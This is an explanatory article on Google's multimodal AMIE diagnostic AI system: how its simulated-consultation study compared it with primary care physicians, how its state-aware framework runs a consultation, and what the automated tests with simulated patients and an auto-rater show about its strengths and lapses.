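# Multimodal AMIE: the Nature Medicine study comparing a diagnostic AI with primary care physicians

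## AMIE and the study published in Nature Medicine

AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is Google's research AI system for medical conversations. It questions a patient by chat, works out which conditions could explain the problem and proposes what to do about it. In May 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study of a multimodal version of AMIE, which can work with images and documents as well as typed text. In simulated consultations, this version scored higher than primary care physicians (PCPs) on most of the researchers' measures.

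Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025) had described the experiment a year earlier in a preprint, *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*. Together with two organisations that run medical exams in Canada and India, they wrote 105 patient scenarios. A trained actor played each patient twice, once with AMIE and once with one of 19 PCPs, for a total of 210 text-chat consultations. During the chat, the actor could share a skin photograph, a clinical document such as a lab report, or an electrocardiogram (ECG), which traces the heart's electrical activity. The study calls these artifacts. Eighteen specialist physicians then rated the consultations without knowing which ones AMIE had conducted. They scored AMIE higher than the PCPs on 7 of 9 measures of artifact handling, and AMIE also did better on 29 of 32 other measures, including diagnostic accuracy.

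Nobody in the study was ill, so the finding is about performance in something close to a medical exam. Saab and colleagues call AMIE an evolving research system and do not intend it for clinical use at this stage.

### What a diagnostic conversation involves

A consultation usually opens with history-taking. The doctor asks what brought the patient in, then asks about earlier illnesses, medicines, family and social circumstances, and symptoms elsewhere in the body. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) cites research from 1992 for the belief that history-taking alone yields 60–80% of diagnoses in some settings.

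As the patient answers questions, the doctor builds a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the problem, ordered by likelihood. Chest pain might come from the heart, acid reflux or a strained muscle, and each possibility suggests a different next question. In Google's studies of text-only and multimodal AMIE, the system and the physicians each had to submit a list of three to ten conditions after every consultation. The researchers used these lists to compute top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct condition is among the first k. Top-1 accuracy includes only cases where the correct condition is listed first, while top-3 accuracy also includes those where it is second or third.

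The doctor then proposes a management plan, which covers tests, treatment, referral and follow-up. Examiners can be specific about what the plan should include. Tu and colleagues cite a sample scenario from the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians in which the patient is coughing up blood. A good candidate should suggest a chest X-ray, a detailed CT scan, a bronchoscopy (a look inside the airways with a camera) and a breathing test. The candidate should also know the options for treating bronchiectasis, a disease of damaged and widened airways. These include chest physiotherapy, antibiotics, and drugs that loosen mucus or open the airways.

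Throughout the consultation, the doctor also has to earn the patient's trust, explain things clearly and respond to worry. In the text-only study, most of the ratings came from questions about empathy and communication.

A doctor in a clinic can look at a rash or read a lab printout, but a patient in a text chat has to describe them and may leave out important details, such as the precise value on a blood test. Saab and colleagues argue that some information can hardly be conveyed by typing at all, because assessing a skin condition remotely requires a photograph and retyping a specialist's letter into a chat box is impractical. Relying on text also puts people with weaker language or digital skills at a disadvantage. Doctors and patients already use ordinary messaging apps to exchange photos and lab results, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, where formal patient portals are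 less common, although this raises concerns about confidentiality and incomplete medical records.

Saab and colleagues chose the study's artifacts based on what a patient at home could plausibly send. Most people can photograph their skin or scan a letter. ECGs are a less obvious choice, and the researchers concede that they may remain infrequent in remote care, but more and more consumer wearables can record one.

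### An exam with actors

Google's researchers based the study's format on the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), which medical schools and licensing bodies around the world use to test practical skill. In an ordinary OSCE, candidates move through a series of timed stations. At many stations, they meet a patient actor, who is trained to play a patient from a written scenario. Candidates might have to take a history, do a physical examination, interpret a test result or counsel the patient, and an examiner scores them against a checklist fixed in advance.

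Scripted scenarios played by actors work well for comparing doctors with an AI system. The scenario's writer decides what the patient has, so there is a correct answer to mark against, whereas a real patient's correct diagnosis is not always known. The same actor can also present the same complaint to both the doctor and the AI, so that neither gets an easier case. In the text-only study, the actors were medical students, residents (doctors still in training) and nurse practitioners, all with OSCE experience.

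The drawback of using actors is that they can only present what somebody has written down. In *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, Palepu and Schaekermann (2026) say of their own later work on a video version of AMIE that even skilled actors cannot fully reproduce the complexity and unpredictability of real encounters. The chat format also rules out physical examination, a normal part of an OSCE, because nobody can press on an abdomen or listen to a chest through a messaging window.

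### The text-only AMIE

Karthikesalingam and Natarajan (2024) announced the first version of the system in *AMIE* in January 2024. It could not receive or interpret images. The accompanying preprint, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), reported results from 149 scenarios. Specialists rated AMIE above the physicians on 28 of 32 axes (individual rating questions), and patient actors did so on 24 of 26. The version published in *Nature* in April 2025 has 159 scenarios, with AMIE ahead on 30 of 32 axes for specialists and 25 of 26 for patient actors. The ten additional scenarios are presumably the ten that the *Nature* paper lists separately as patients with no new worrying diagnosis, such as someone whose constipation has cleared up.

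This version of AMIE was quite different from the one in *Nature Medicine*. Its developers took PaLM 2, a Google language model, and trained it further on medical exam questions, summaries of hospital notes and transcripts from a licensed collection of 98,919 conversations recorded at US clinics. Such transcripts are noisy and omit many diseases, so the developers also simulated consultations. Copies of AMIE played the doctor, the patient and a moderator that decided when the chat was over. Another copy, which had the correct diagnosis, criticised the doctor's side of the conversation, and the doctor copy then tried again with the same patient. The developers produced these consultations in batches of 11,686, covering 5,230 conditions, and added them to the training data after the first round. For each reply to an actor, AMIE summarised the case and its current differential, drafted a response,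 and revised the draft for accuracy, format and empathy.

The study compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians, half of them in India and half in Canada. The actors ended each chat after 20 minutes at most, and 33 specialists divided the rating among themselves. AMIE's top-k accuracy was higher than the physicians' at every k from 1 to 10. AMIE always listed ten conditions, while the physicians listed 5.36 on average, and a longer list is more likely to contain the right answer. That could explain some of the gap at high values of k, but it cannot explain AMIE's lead at k = 1, where only the first diagnosis counts.

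Tu and colleagues also had AMIE produce differential diagnoses from transcripts of the physicians' consultations. These were about as accurate as the ones from AMIE's own consultations, and clearly more accurate than those the physicians had made from the same conversations. So the physicians had asked good enough questions, and AMIE's lead came from making better use of the answers. An AI model scored this comparison, though its scores elsewhere in the study agreed well with the specialists'.

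The differences were significant on all but a few axes. The specialists' ratings did not differ significantly on whether the advice to move the patient to an in-person or video visit was appropriate, or on whether the consultation was free of made-up facts. The patient actors' ratings did not differ significantly on how well the doctor acknowledged mistakes, a question that applied to only 46 consultations.

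The physicians had two practice sessions with the chat tool and no other training. Doctors write to patients mostly about prescription refills or test results, and seldom conduct a whole consultation in writing. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan accepted that the design probably underestimates the value of human conversation, since it mirrored how consumers use chatbots and not how clinicians work. AMIE's replies were also much longer and more neatly structured than the physicians', which may have affected the empathy scores because a reader may take length as a sign of time and care. Tu and colleagues raise this possibility, and they cannot rule it out with their data.

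The mix of cases also differed from ordinary primary care. Only about 13 of the 159 scenarios involved a patient without a new disease, whereas most primary care work is ruling disease out. A tendency to overdiagnose would therefore do little to lower a system's score. The scenarios did not cover paediatrics, psychiatry, intensive care or the management of hospital inpatients.

Tu and colleagues describe fairness as an open question that their protocol could do little to answer. In their simulations, AMIE's diagnostic accuracy fell when the simulated patient had low English literacy, which suggests that the question matters. They also did not test AMIE as an aid to physicians, which they considered an important next step because medicine needs expert oversight. Every consultation used only typed text, so the study did not test whether AMIE could interpret a photograph or a lab report, or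 whether it would ask for one.

### From preprint to journal

The multimodal study addressed that last gap. *AMIE gains vision* (Saab and Freyberg, 2025) announced the work on 1 May 2025, the same month as the preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in May 2026. Unlike its predecessor, the new system had no special medical training. Its base model, the general-purpose AI model it was built on, was the publicly available Gemini 2.0 Flash. The team built a program around this model, called the state-aware framework, that keeps a record of the information AMIE has about the patient and selects the next step, such as asking for a photograph.

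Saab and Freyberg's announcement included an early test of AMIE with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. In automated simulations, the newer model raised AMIE's top-3 accuracy from 0.59 to 0.65, a gain that they thought physicians would still have to confirm. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced one model of that family on 13 October 2026, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced another on 10 November. The version of AMIE compared with physicians therefore ran on a model several generations behind the current one. The same framework with a Gemini 4 model would probably do better on the same scenarios, but this is an extrapolation, and a stronger base model would not address the limits of using chat and actors.

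### Funding and access to the system

Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the multimodal study. All of its authors are or were Alphabet employees and may own stock in the company. GoodLabs Studio and Intel Medical in North America, and the JSS Academy of Higher Education and Research in India, helped conduct the simulated exams as outside partners. The PCPs and specialist raters also came from those two regions. These arrangements make the scores somewhat more independent of the company, but Google's researchers designed the comparison, analysed the results and wrote the new questions on the handling of artifacts, the study's main novelty. Much of the rest of the marking scheme comes from forms that the UK's Royal College of Physicians and General Medical Council use to rate doctors.

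Outside researchers can only partly check the work. Saab and colleagues have not published their code or the specific prompts, the written instructions that steer the base model. They say that the code depends on Google's internal tools and, more importantly, that they see a safety risk in people deploying a medical AI system unmonitored. When the preprint appeared, any developer could use the base model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, through Google Cloud. The preprint also describes the framework step by step, and the collections of skin photographs and ECGs behind many of the scenarios are public. An outside team could use these to build a similar system, but could not rerun the one compared with the 19 physicians.

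## How the system runs a consultation

In AMIE, a program called the state-aware framework sits between the patient and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the model does not simply answer each message by following written instructions on how to behave like a doctor. Before AMIE replies, the framework also prompts Gemini for output the patient never sees, such as an updated case summary, a revised differential diagnosis, or a judgement on whether to stop asking questions. This output determines what AMIE does next.

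Saab and colleagues divide the consultation into three phases. AMIE takes a history, then gives a diagnosis and a management plan, then answers any remaining questions. The program fixes that order, but Gemini's answers determine when each phase ends.

### What the program stores

The program keeps a patient profile, a structured record that is nearly empty when the chat opens. It has fields for the main complaint and how it developed, the patient's age, sex and race, past illnesses, family history, social and travel history, and medicines. It covers both the symptoms the patient reports and those they deny, because chest pain without breathlessness suggests different causes from chest pain with it.

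The profile also lists knowledge gaps in order of priority. These are missing pieces of information that would help with the diagnosis, such as a family history of heart disease or the appearance of a rash.

The other main part of the state is an internal differential diagnosis. Gemini generates it only after the opening exchanges have supplied some basic information, and the developers can set how often Gemini revises it. The patient does not see this version, so AMIE can use early possibilities to choose its next question without alarming the patient about a disease that the answer may rule out.

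Gemini also receives the whole conversation so far, including any photographs and documents. The state is a summary of that material, written by Gemini. If the summary omits something, the conversation still contains it, but the steps that rely on the summary can go wrong.

### Phase 1: taking the history

As the patient replies, the program adds the new information to the profile and has Gemini revise the differential diagnosis. It then sends Gemini the conversation and the current differential in a separate query to decide whether to ask more questions or move on. The only criterion Saab and colleagues name is whether there is enough information for a reasonable differential. They give no numerical threshold, so the decision depends on Gemini's judgement.

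*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a related version of AMIE that takes a history but leaves all individual medical advice to a physician who reviews the case afterwards. g-AMIE moves on when Gemini has enough information for a first differential diagnosis, or when the chat reaches a maximum number of turns.

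If multimodal AMIE continues with the history, Gemini writes questions about the gaps in the profile and the conditions it cannot yet tell apart. Sometimes an artifact would answer a question better than words. If a patient mentions a rash, AMIE should ask for a photograph, and it can then ask for another angle, better lighting or an older picture showing how the rash used to look. If a patient has heart symptoms, AMIE should ask for an ECG, if one is available.

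When an artifact arrives, the program prompts Gemini to describe it in detail. For a skin image, the description covers the form, colour and location of the marks on the body. For an ECG, it covers heart rate, rhythm, the main waves and the intervals between them. Saab and colleagues want the important features written down so that the system can use them in the rest of the conversation.

In one of the study's printed transcripts, the patient was a 39-year-old man with chest pain from costochondritis, an inflammation of the cartilage that joins the ribs to the breastbone. After he shared his ECG, AMIE described it feature by feature, from the heart rate to the QT interval (the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover). It concluded that the ECG looked normal but warned that a normal ECG does not rule out every heart condition. It then asked how long after the pain began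 the ECG had been taken, and whether the diagnostic centre had commented on it.

### Phase 2: diagnosis and plan

Once AMIE has enough information to form a differential, it asks questions meant to support or refute particular conditions on the list before presenting the differential. Many of its earlier questions were broad. Gemini again determines when AMIE has asked enough.

According to the preprint, AMIE then presents a ranked list of five to ten conditions with the evidence for each, including findings from the artifacts. None of the three AMIE transcripts that Saab and colleagues print in full includes a list that long. AMIE named only one condition for a woman with small bumps on her forearm (molluscum contagiosum, a viral skin infection) and for a woman with fatigue (hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid). It told the man with chest pain that costochondritis or a muscle strain was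 most likely, and that other musculoskeletal problems or pain from elsewhere in the body were possible.

In all three cases, AMIE gave a list of ten conditions only in the report it wrote afterwards. The list for the man with chest pain included a blood clot in the lung and a tear in the aorta, which AMIE had not mentioned to him. This is not necessarily a fault, since a doctor might also keep remote possibilities private. But the study's accuracy figures are based on the written lists, so AMIE gets credit for diagnoses that the patient may not have heard.

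Gemini then draws up a management plan from the conversation, the profile and the differential. AMIE can deliver the plan over several messages so that the patient can ask about each part. AMIE first told the woman with the bumps that a skin scraping or biopsy could confirm the diagnosis. It then explained what the procedure involves, said that it could not order the test itself, and advised her to see a dermatologist or her own doctor.

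### Phase 3 and the written report

In the last phase, AMIE answers the patient's remaining questions and may go back to a photograph or test result to explain a point. It can still add new facts to the profile. The chat ends once AMIE has explained the plan, dealt with the patient's questions and reached a natural stopping point.

Gemini then writes a structured report from the full conversation and the final state. The report contains:

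- a final differential
- a management plan, with the timing of any follow-up and the reason for it
- whether the patient needs a video call or an in-person visit, and why
- the findings in the artifacts that influenced the diagnosis or the plan.

Gemini can search the web for current medical knowledge and guidelines when it writes the management plan. The preprint mentions no such search during the chat, so the plan in the report may be better than the one AMIE gave the patient. The specialists rated AMIE on both the transcript and the report, so their scores for management partly reflect work that Gemini did after the chat ended.

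The whole procedure looks roughly like this in pseudocode, based on the preprint's description:

```
profile = basic details only
gaps = everything still to find out
differential = none

# Phase 1: history-taking
repeat:
    update profile and gaps from the conversation
    if opening exchanges are over and a revision is due:
        revise differential              # hidden from patient
    if Gemini judges the information sufficient:
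        go to Phase 2
    ask about a gap, or request an artifact
    wait for reply
    if reply includes an artifact:
        describe its features

# Phase 2: diagnosis and management
repeat:
    ask a question that tests the differential
    revise differential
until Gemini judges the differential ready
present differential with evidence
draw up plan and explain it

# Phase 3: follow-up
repeat:
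    answer questions, using differential and plan
until the patient has no more questions

# After the chat
write final differential and artifact findings
search the web and write management plan
```

### A missing photograph

Saab and colleagues show the hidden state beside the chat for parts of two consultations. In one, the patient described small, raised red spots on her hands that seemed to form a line. They itched intensely, especially at night. The rash had spread to her waist, and her husband had started to itch too.

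At this point, the state listed two gaps. The exact cause of the rash was unknown, and the patient had not provided any images. Scabies, an infestation of mites that burrow into the skin, was already first in the differential as a suspected diagnosis. Lice came second, and contact dermatitis, a reaction to something that has touched the skin, came third.

AMIE asked the patient for a picture of the spots on her hands and the rash on her waist, and whether she had tried any creams or remedies. She sent an image and said ice packs and cool water gave some relief. AMIE described small, raised red spots on her fingers and hand, in a line as she had said. It then asked whether her husband had a similar rash and whether either of them had travelled or been exposed to anything new. AMIE updated its state to mark both gaps as resolved and upgrade scabies from a suspected to a probable diagnosis.

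The framework worked as intended here. The missing image appeared in the state as a gap, which led AMIE to request it, and the image raised AMIE's confidence in a diagnosis. But it did not change the order of the differential. The patient had already described the line of spots well, and the photograph confirmed her description. Her husband's symptoms were also listed in the state as a second reason for the higher confidence. A photograph would presumably matter more with a patient who could only say that they had a rash.

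The updated state also made the consultation look slightly more complete than it was. AMIE had asked to see both the hands and the waist, but the state recorded images of the hands only and did not list the waist as a remaining gap. It marked the cause of the rash as resolved when scabies was still only probable.

### Blood results missing from the state

In the other example, the woman with fatigue said in her first message that she had been tired and gaining weight for six months, and she attached blood test results. They pointed clearly to an underactive thyroid. Her level of thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which the body releases to make the thyroid work harder, was 10.0, against a normal range of 0.4 to 4.0. T3 and T4, the hormones that the thyroid produces, were both below normal.

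AMIE acknowledged that the patient had had some blood work done, but did not discuss the results. Over its first four messages, it asked eight questions, about her mood and energy, medicines, hair and skin, family history, bowel habits, weight, tolerance of cold, and muscles. Her answers fitted hypothyroidism well, and the state listed it as the probable diagnosis. Yet the state still listed thyroid function as a gap and included a note that test results would be helpful. It also contained a comment that her symptoms did not clearly indicate hypothyroidism, which conflicted with its differential diagnosis.

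AMIE did not ask for the supposedly missing results either. It said it had a good understanding of her situation, summarised what she had told it without mentioning the blood test, and invited questions. She agreed with the summary and asked AMIE to take her through the results. AMIE then discussed them correctly, giving the TSH value with its normal range and noting that T3 and T4 were low and the blood count normal. The program marked the gap as resolved. Hashimoto's thyroiditis, an autoimmune disease that damages the thyroid, replaced depression in the top three conditions.

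Saab and colleagues present this exchange as an example of AMIE using a document to fill a gap. They mention that the patient had provided the results in her first message, but do not explain why the state lacked them. Gemini could read the document, since it reported the values accurately when she asked, but the system did not add the results to the state when they arrived. The delay did little harm because AMIE had already ranked the right diagnosis first from the symptoms alone. If the document had shown a dangerously abnormal result in a patient with vague symptoms, eight general questions could have wasted valuable time.

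The report written after this consultation put anaemia fourth on the differential, although the patient's haemoglobin and red cell count were normal. It also left out Hashimoto's thyroiditis, which had just entered the top three in the state. Gemini evidently did not copy the report's differential from the state.

The other two transcripts contain similar lapses. The man with chest pain answered questions about his symptoms, injuries, medicines, family, smoking and stress over eight messages. AMIE then summarised the case without having asked for an ECG, although the preprint gives heart symptoms as an example of when it might request one. The ECG came up only because AMIE asked whether he wanted to share anything else. Later, he said he had no swelling or tenderness, and AMIE treated the absence of tenderness as evidence. Its next message also cited as evidence his statement at the start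 that pressing on the area made the pain worse. The woman with the bumps mentioned that she went to public pools about twice a week, but AMIE later asked her whether she had been to one.

Saab and colleagues chose these three transcripts from consultations in which AMIE reached the correct diagnosis, so they cannot show how often such lapses happen or lead to a wrong diagnosis. They do show that AMIE can lose track of what the patient has said even though it stores a state.

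In both the thyroid and the chest pain consultations, the overlooked artifact came up right after AMIE summarised the case and invited a response. The summary is therefore a useful safeguard, but it depends on the patient noticing what is missing. The actors had the artifacts in their scripts and had been told to share them. A real patient might assume AMIE had already taken the blood results into account, or might not think an old ECG worth mentioning.

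Two later versions of AMIE make the summary a fixed step. g-AMIE must ask the patient to confirm that its summary is accurate before ending the conversation. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) adapted the multimodal study's framework for real patients about to see a doctor. Their version summarises the case and invites corrections before offering any possible diagnosis.

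### Why the developers did not rely on one long prompt

Saab and colleagues expected an explicit framework to work better than a sophisticated prompt alone for a task as changeable and safety-critical as diagnosis. They accept that a prompt alone might achieve a good deal, because models have become much better at following complex instructions. But with a single prompt, the model has to follow the instructions, keep track of the case, choose the next question, determine when to stop and write a friendly reply all at once. The framework splits several of these tasks into separate requests. This gives the developers more control over the conversation, and should make it easier to track what remains uncertain and to use artifacts deliberately. In their automated tests, the same model diagnosed more accurately with the framework than without it.

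Another reason for the framework is how a consultation ought to feel. A language model may reach the right diagnosis after two or three messages, but clinicians who gave feedback on the system preferred it to take a thorough history first, so that it did not commit too early. Earlier research also found that medical chats tend to fall into phases, with the clinician mostly collecting information at the start and mostly giving it later. The framework builds this pattern into the program.

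The program requires a history before a diagnosis, but Gemini determines what goes into the state, which gaps matter and when the history is complete. The program has no independent way to detect errors in these judgments. The patient can also disrupt the order. When the woman with fatigue asked about her blood results, AMIE told her they were consistent with hypothyroidism, although the state still had her in the history-taking phase. The reply was sensible, but it came without the separate round of testing questions that the framework prescribes before a diagnosis.

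This design lets researchers inspect the intermediate results. In a study with real patients, Brodeur and colleagues ran AMIE on the newer Gemini 2.5 models and extracted the differential at every turn, along with the probability AMIE gave each condition. AMIE produced accurate differentials early in the conversation, but its uncertainty fell by a similar amount over time whether or not the final differential was correct.

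That result is worrying for any system that uses its own confidence to decide when to stop asking questions. If confidence rises just as much in the cases AMIE gets wrong, the program cannot use it to identify which patients need more questions. The evidence is thin, because the final list missed the diagnosis in only 10 of 98 patients and the system differed from the one in the multimodal study. Still, supplementing Gemini's judgement with a fixed minimum of essential questions seems sensible.

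### When an important fact comes late

Saab and colleagues concede that the fixed order has a drawback. Suppose AMIE has recommended an antibiotic, and the patient then mentions that penicillin once gave them a severe rash. A doctor would go back and change the prescription. In AMIE's framework, the patient is already in the third phase, where the program can add the allergy to the profile and Gemini uses the existing differential and plan to answer questions. The preprint describes no way to return to the second phase, where AMIE would draw up a new plan.

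Gemini might still respond well, because it has the whole conversation as input and a capable model would probably detect that the allergy conflicts with the drug it has just suggested. But nothing in the described procedure requires it to check, and the transcripts show that it can miss things the patient has said. Gemini could also catch the conflict in the report, since it writes the final plan from the full conversation, but by then the patient has left the chat with the old advice. Saab and colleagues suggest that the system needs more fluid transitions between phases for such situations.

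A more careful history would reduce the problem. AMIE asked about allergies in two of the three printed consultations. In the third, it didn't ask the woman with fatigue about allergies but told her about levothyroxine, a hormone tablet, though it left the prescription to a doctor. Some late corrections are unavoidable even with a careful history, because patients forget things or don't realise that a fact matters until they hear the name of a drug.

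Later versions of AMIE handle this in different ways. g-AMIE, described by Vedadi and colleagues, avoids much of the difficulty by keeping the plan out of the conversation. It collects the history, checks its summary with the patient and takes final questions before it writes a proposed diagnosis and plan, which a physician can edit or reject. If the patient mentions an allergy in the last minute of the chat, g-AMIE has not yet written the plan.

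Brodeur and colleagues kept the diagnosis in the conversation but made the final phase more flexible. Their version has five phases, and its state includes a draft management plan from early on, so AMIE can revise the plan as it learns more. In the final phase, it can also update its assessment in certain cases while the patient continues to ask questions. The stakes were lower in that study because AMIE offered only possibilities to discuss with a doctor the patient was due to see within five days. The video system in Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, is more flexible still, with a separate component that adds, drops and reorders goals throughout the conversation.

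## Automated tests of image reading and of the system's design

The study with actors compared physicians only with the finished system. Saab and colleagues used cheaper automated tests to choose a base model and find out whether the state-aware framework helped. They tested whether Gemini could read artifacts outside any conversation. They also had AMIE hold consultations with patients played by an AI model, and another AI model scored them. The evidence that the framework improves on plain Gemini therefore comes entirely from these simulated consultations.

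### Reading artifacts on their own

The developers tried three Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on four sets of test material:

- SCIN, the Skin Condition Image Network, contains more than 10,000 images of common skin problems that people in the US contributed through Google Search. Dermatologists added probable diagnoses.
- PTB-XL contains about 22,000 ten-second ECG recordings from 18,000 patients, with diagnoses that cardiologists validated.
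- ECG-QA consists of questions about ECG recordings, including those in PTB-XL. Some ask for a yes or no, others for a choice between options or a free answer. The part the developers used, which deals with one ECG at a time, has 41,093 test items.
- ClinicalDoc-QA is the developers' own set of questions about 81 anonymised clinical notes. One example asks for the patient's haemoglobin level and its normal range. The developers generated the questions and answers automatically, and clinicians then corrected them.

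For SCIN and PTB-XL, the model received an image with some patient details and had to list probable diagnoses. The developers scored these lists by top-1, top-3 and top-10 accuracy. For the two question sets, the model's answer had to match the correct one exactly.

PTB-XL stores each ECG as a digital signal, but a patient in a chat would send a picture. The developers therefore used ECG-Image-Kit, a program that draws the signals as traces on simulated ECG paper, and a clinical reviewer checked the images. Pictures are harder to interpret because software with the raw signal can calculate the heart rate or the width of a wave directly, whereas a model with only a picture has to estimate them from the grid and may miss fine detail. The model also had no list of possible diagnoses to choose from, as it would in a typical ECG classification test. Saab and colleagues caution that these differences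 make it difficult to compare their scores with published ones.

Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than the smaller 1.5 Flash on all four sets. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also smaller than 1.5 Pro but matched or beat it on every set. The developers chose 2.0 Flash as AMIE's base model for these results and for its speed, reasoning and conversational fluency. Saab and colleagues call the model's ability robust for skin images and documents, but only sufficient for a baseline on ECGs.

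These tests, which the developers call perception tests, measure more than perception. In the SCIN and PTB-XL tests, the model could misread the image and still name the right disease from the patient's details, or read the image correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. The two question sets come closer to testing whether the model can read an artifact, but the pages in ClinicalDoc-QA were clean images made from PDF files, which are easier to read than a tilted phone photo of a lab report.

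ECGs are still difficult for newer general-purpose models. In *CardioBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models on heart care, ECG interpretation was the weakest task, with an average score of 17.25 and a best of 20.15. The same models scored between 35.19 and 51.68 on other cardiovascular images. *ECG-R1* (2026) reports that multimodal models often give plausible but clinically wrong ECG readings, and that severe hallucinations are widespread. AMIE's feature-by-feature description of a tracing can therefore look thorough and still be wrong.

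### Simulated patients

The developers simulated whole consultations because a model that reads a photograph well may still ask poor questions or forget the answers. The simulation had three steps: writing a patient scenario, generating the conversation and scoring it.

The scenarios started from real or realistic artifacts. For skin problems, the developers used SCIN and PAD-UFES-20, a collection of smartphone pictures of skin lesions. Both include details such as the patient's age, sex, symptoms and medical history, so the developers didn't have to invent any at this stage. For ECGs, PTB-XL gives only age and sex, so Gemini 2.0 Flash searched the web and filled in plausible symptoms, family and social history and risk factors for the condition on the ECG. For documents, the organisations that wrote the scenarios for the human actors created both the patients and their paperwork.

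Gemini then turned each set of details into a script covering what the patient says first, what they reveal only if asked, what worries them, what they hope to get from the consultation and what they might ask. The script left out the diagnosis so that AMIE had to work it out.

In the second step, a language model played the patient, and AMIE ran the consultation with its usual framework. The developers instructed the simulated patient to answer truthfully in short, casual messages, to follow rules on politeness and not to give too much information at once. The simulated patient could upload an artifact if the script included one and AMIE asked for it. The chat ended at a natural conclusion or after a maximum number of turns, and AMIE then wrote its usual report.

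A simulated patient like this is probably easier to interview than a real one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks outside medicine. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, and AI systems succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users said things like "please" or "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for humans. *PSI-Bench* (2026) warns that simulated patients with depression can be implicitly cooperative and improve unrealistically fast. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) lists other known faults in simulated patients, including inconsistent characters and inaccurate clinical details.

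AMIE's scores with simulated patients therefore probably overestimate how well it would do with real patients. This is less of a problem when two versions of the system are compared on the same simulated patients, since both benefit. The comparison could even understate the framework's value, because a disorganised interviewer may do almost as well as a methodical one when a patient answers every question clearly and honestly.

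### The auto-rater

In the third step, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the consultation as what Saab and colleagues call an "auto-rater". Unlike AMIE, the auto-rater had access to the correct diagnosis.

The auto-rater measured diagnostic accuracy by checking whether AMIE's written report listed the correct condition, or a synonym for it, first, in the top three or in the top ten. It scored information gathering from 1 to 5, based on whether AMIE asked open questions, let the patient finish, explored their concerns and summarised what it had heard. It scored the management plan on the same scale, based on whether the plan followed good practice and kept the patient safe, for example by sending someone with warning signs to an emergency department.

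Last, the auto-rater judged whether AMIE had hallucinated, answering yes or no. Hallucination covered mentioning something the patient had not said or experienced, making mistaken assumptions or misremembering, claiming access to a patient database, and naming a medicine that does not exist. The list does not explicitly include reporting something in an image that is not there. The specialists in the human study answered separate questions about that kind of error, so the two hallucination measures are not interchangeable.

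### Checking the auto-rater against specialists

An auto-rater is useful only if it ranks consultations in the same order as experts would, so Saab and colleagues checked whether it did. They did not expect its scores to equal a specialist's, because one rater may be more generous than another.

Tu and colleagues introduced this method in the text-only study. A specialist who rated both conversations with the same patient could score AMIE's higher, the physician's higher or both the same. Rank-order agreement is the share of these pairs for which the auto-rater's ranking matches the specialist's. For example, if a specialist gives AMIE 4 and the physician 3, and the auto-rater gives them 5 and 2, the rankings agree.

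Specialists often disagree with each other, so Tu and colleagues had a second specialist rate 139 of the 149 pairs. In tests on four criteria of consultation skill, their auto-rater, which was AMIE itself, predicted the first specialist's rankings about as well as the second specialist did.

Saab and colleagues repeated the check with the new auto-rater for information gathering, management plans and hallucination, again using conversations from the text-only study. On all three, the auto-rater agreed with specialists significantly more often than chance, and about as often as specialists agreed with each other.

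Checking each criterion separately was sensible. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment in which even the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and concludes that each criterion needs its own validation. But Saab and colleagues did not include diagnostic accuracy in their check. Matching a list against a known answer is easier than judging a management plan, though it still involves decisions about near misses. Tu and colleagues had compared an automated grader with specialists on this task and found similar trends, but AMIE's lead over physicians was significant at every list length with the specialists' ratings and only when at least the first three diagnoses counted with the automated grader's.

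The comparison with chance is also weaker evidence than it sounds. One of the baselines was random guessing that picked each result as often as specialists did. Suppose, hypothetically, that specialists prefer AMIE in 60% of pairs, the physician in 15%, and neither in 25%. Such guessing would be right in 0.60² + 0.15² + 0.25² = 44.5% of pairs, while a rater that always picked AMIE would be right in 60% without comparing the two. Specialists in the text-only study did rate AMIE higher on most questions, so an auto-rater that simply favored AI-written text could have beaten chance there.

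A bigger problem is that the conversations contained no artifacts. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), which compared an AI judge with human examiners on 67 recorded practice exams, suggests that agreement is lower when candidates have documents to analyse. Intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was only 0.41 overall but 0.85 at stations where the candidate talked to a patient and had no documents to analyse. The result is preliminary, and the judge was a different model, GPT-4o-mini. Still, good agreement on text-only consultations is weak evidence that an auto-rater can judge how well AMIE discussed an ECG.

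### The framework against plain Gemini

The main use of the simulation was to compare AMIE with a simpler system. The simpler system also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and had instructions for each medical field, but it had no phases and did not use uncertainty about the diagnosis to choose its questions. Saab and colleagues give these results:

| Test cases | System | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-10 | Information gathering (1–5) | Hallucination rate | Management plan (1–5) |
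|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PAD-UFES-20 (skin) | Plain Gemini | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.14 |
| PAD-UFES-20 (skin) | AMIE | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 4.05 | 0.00 | 4.18 |
| SCIN (skin) | Plain Gemini | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 3.99 | 0.01 | 3.60 |
| SCIN (skin) | AMIE | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 4.02 | 0.01 | 3.89 |
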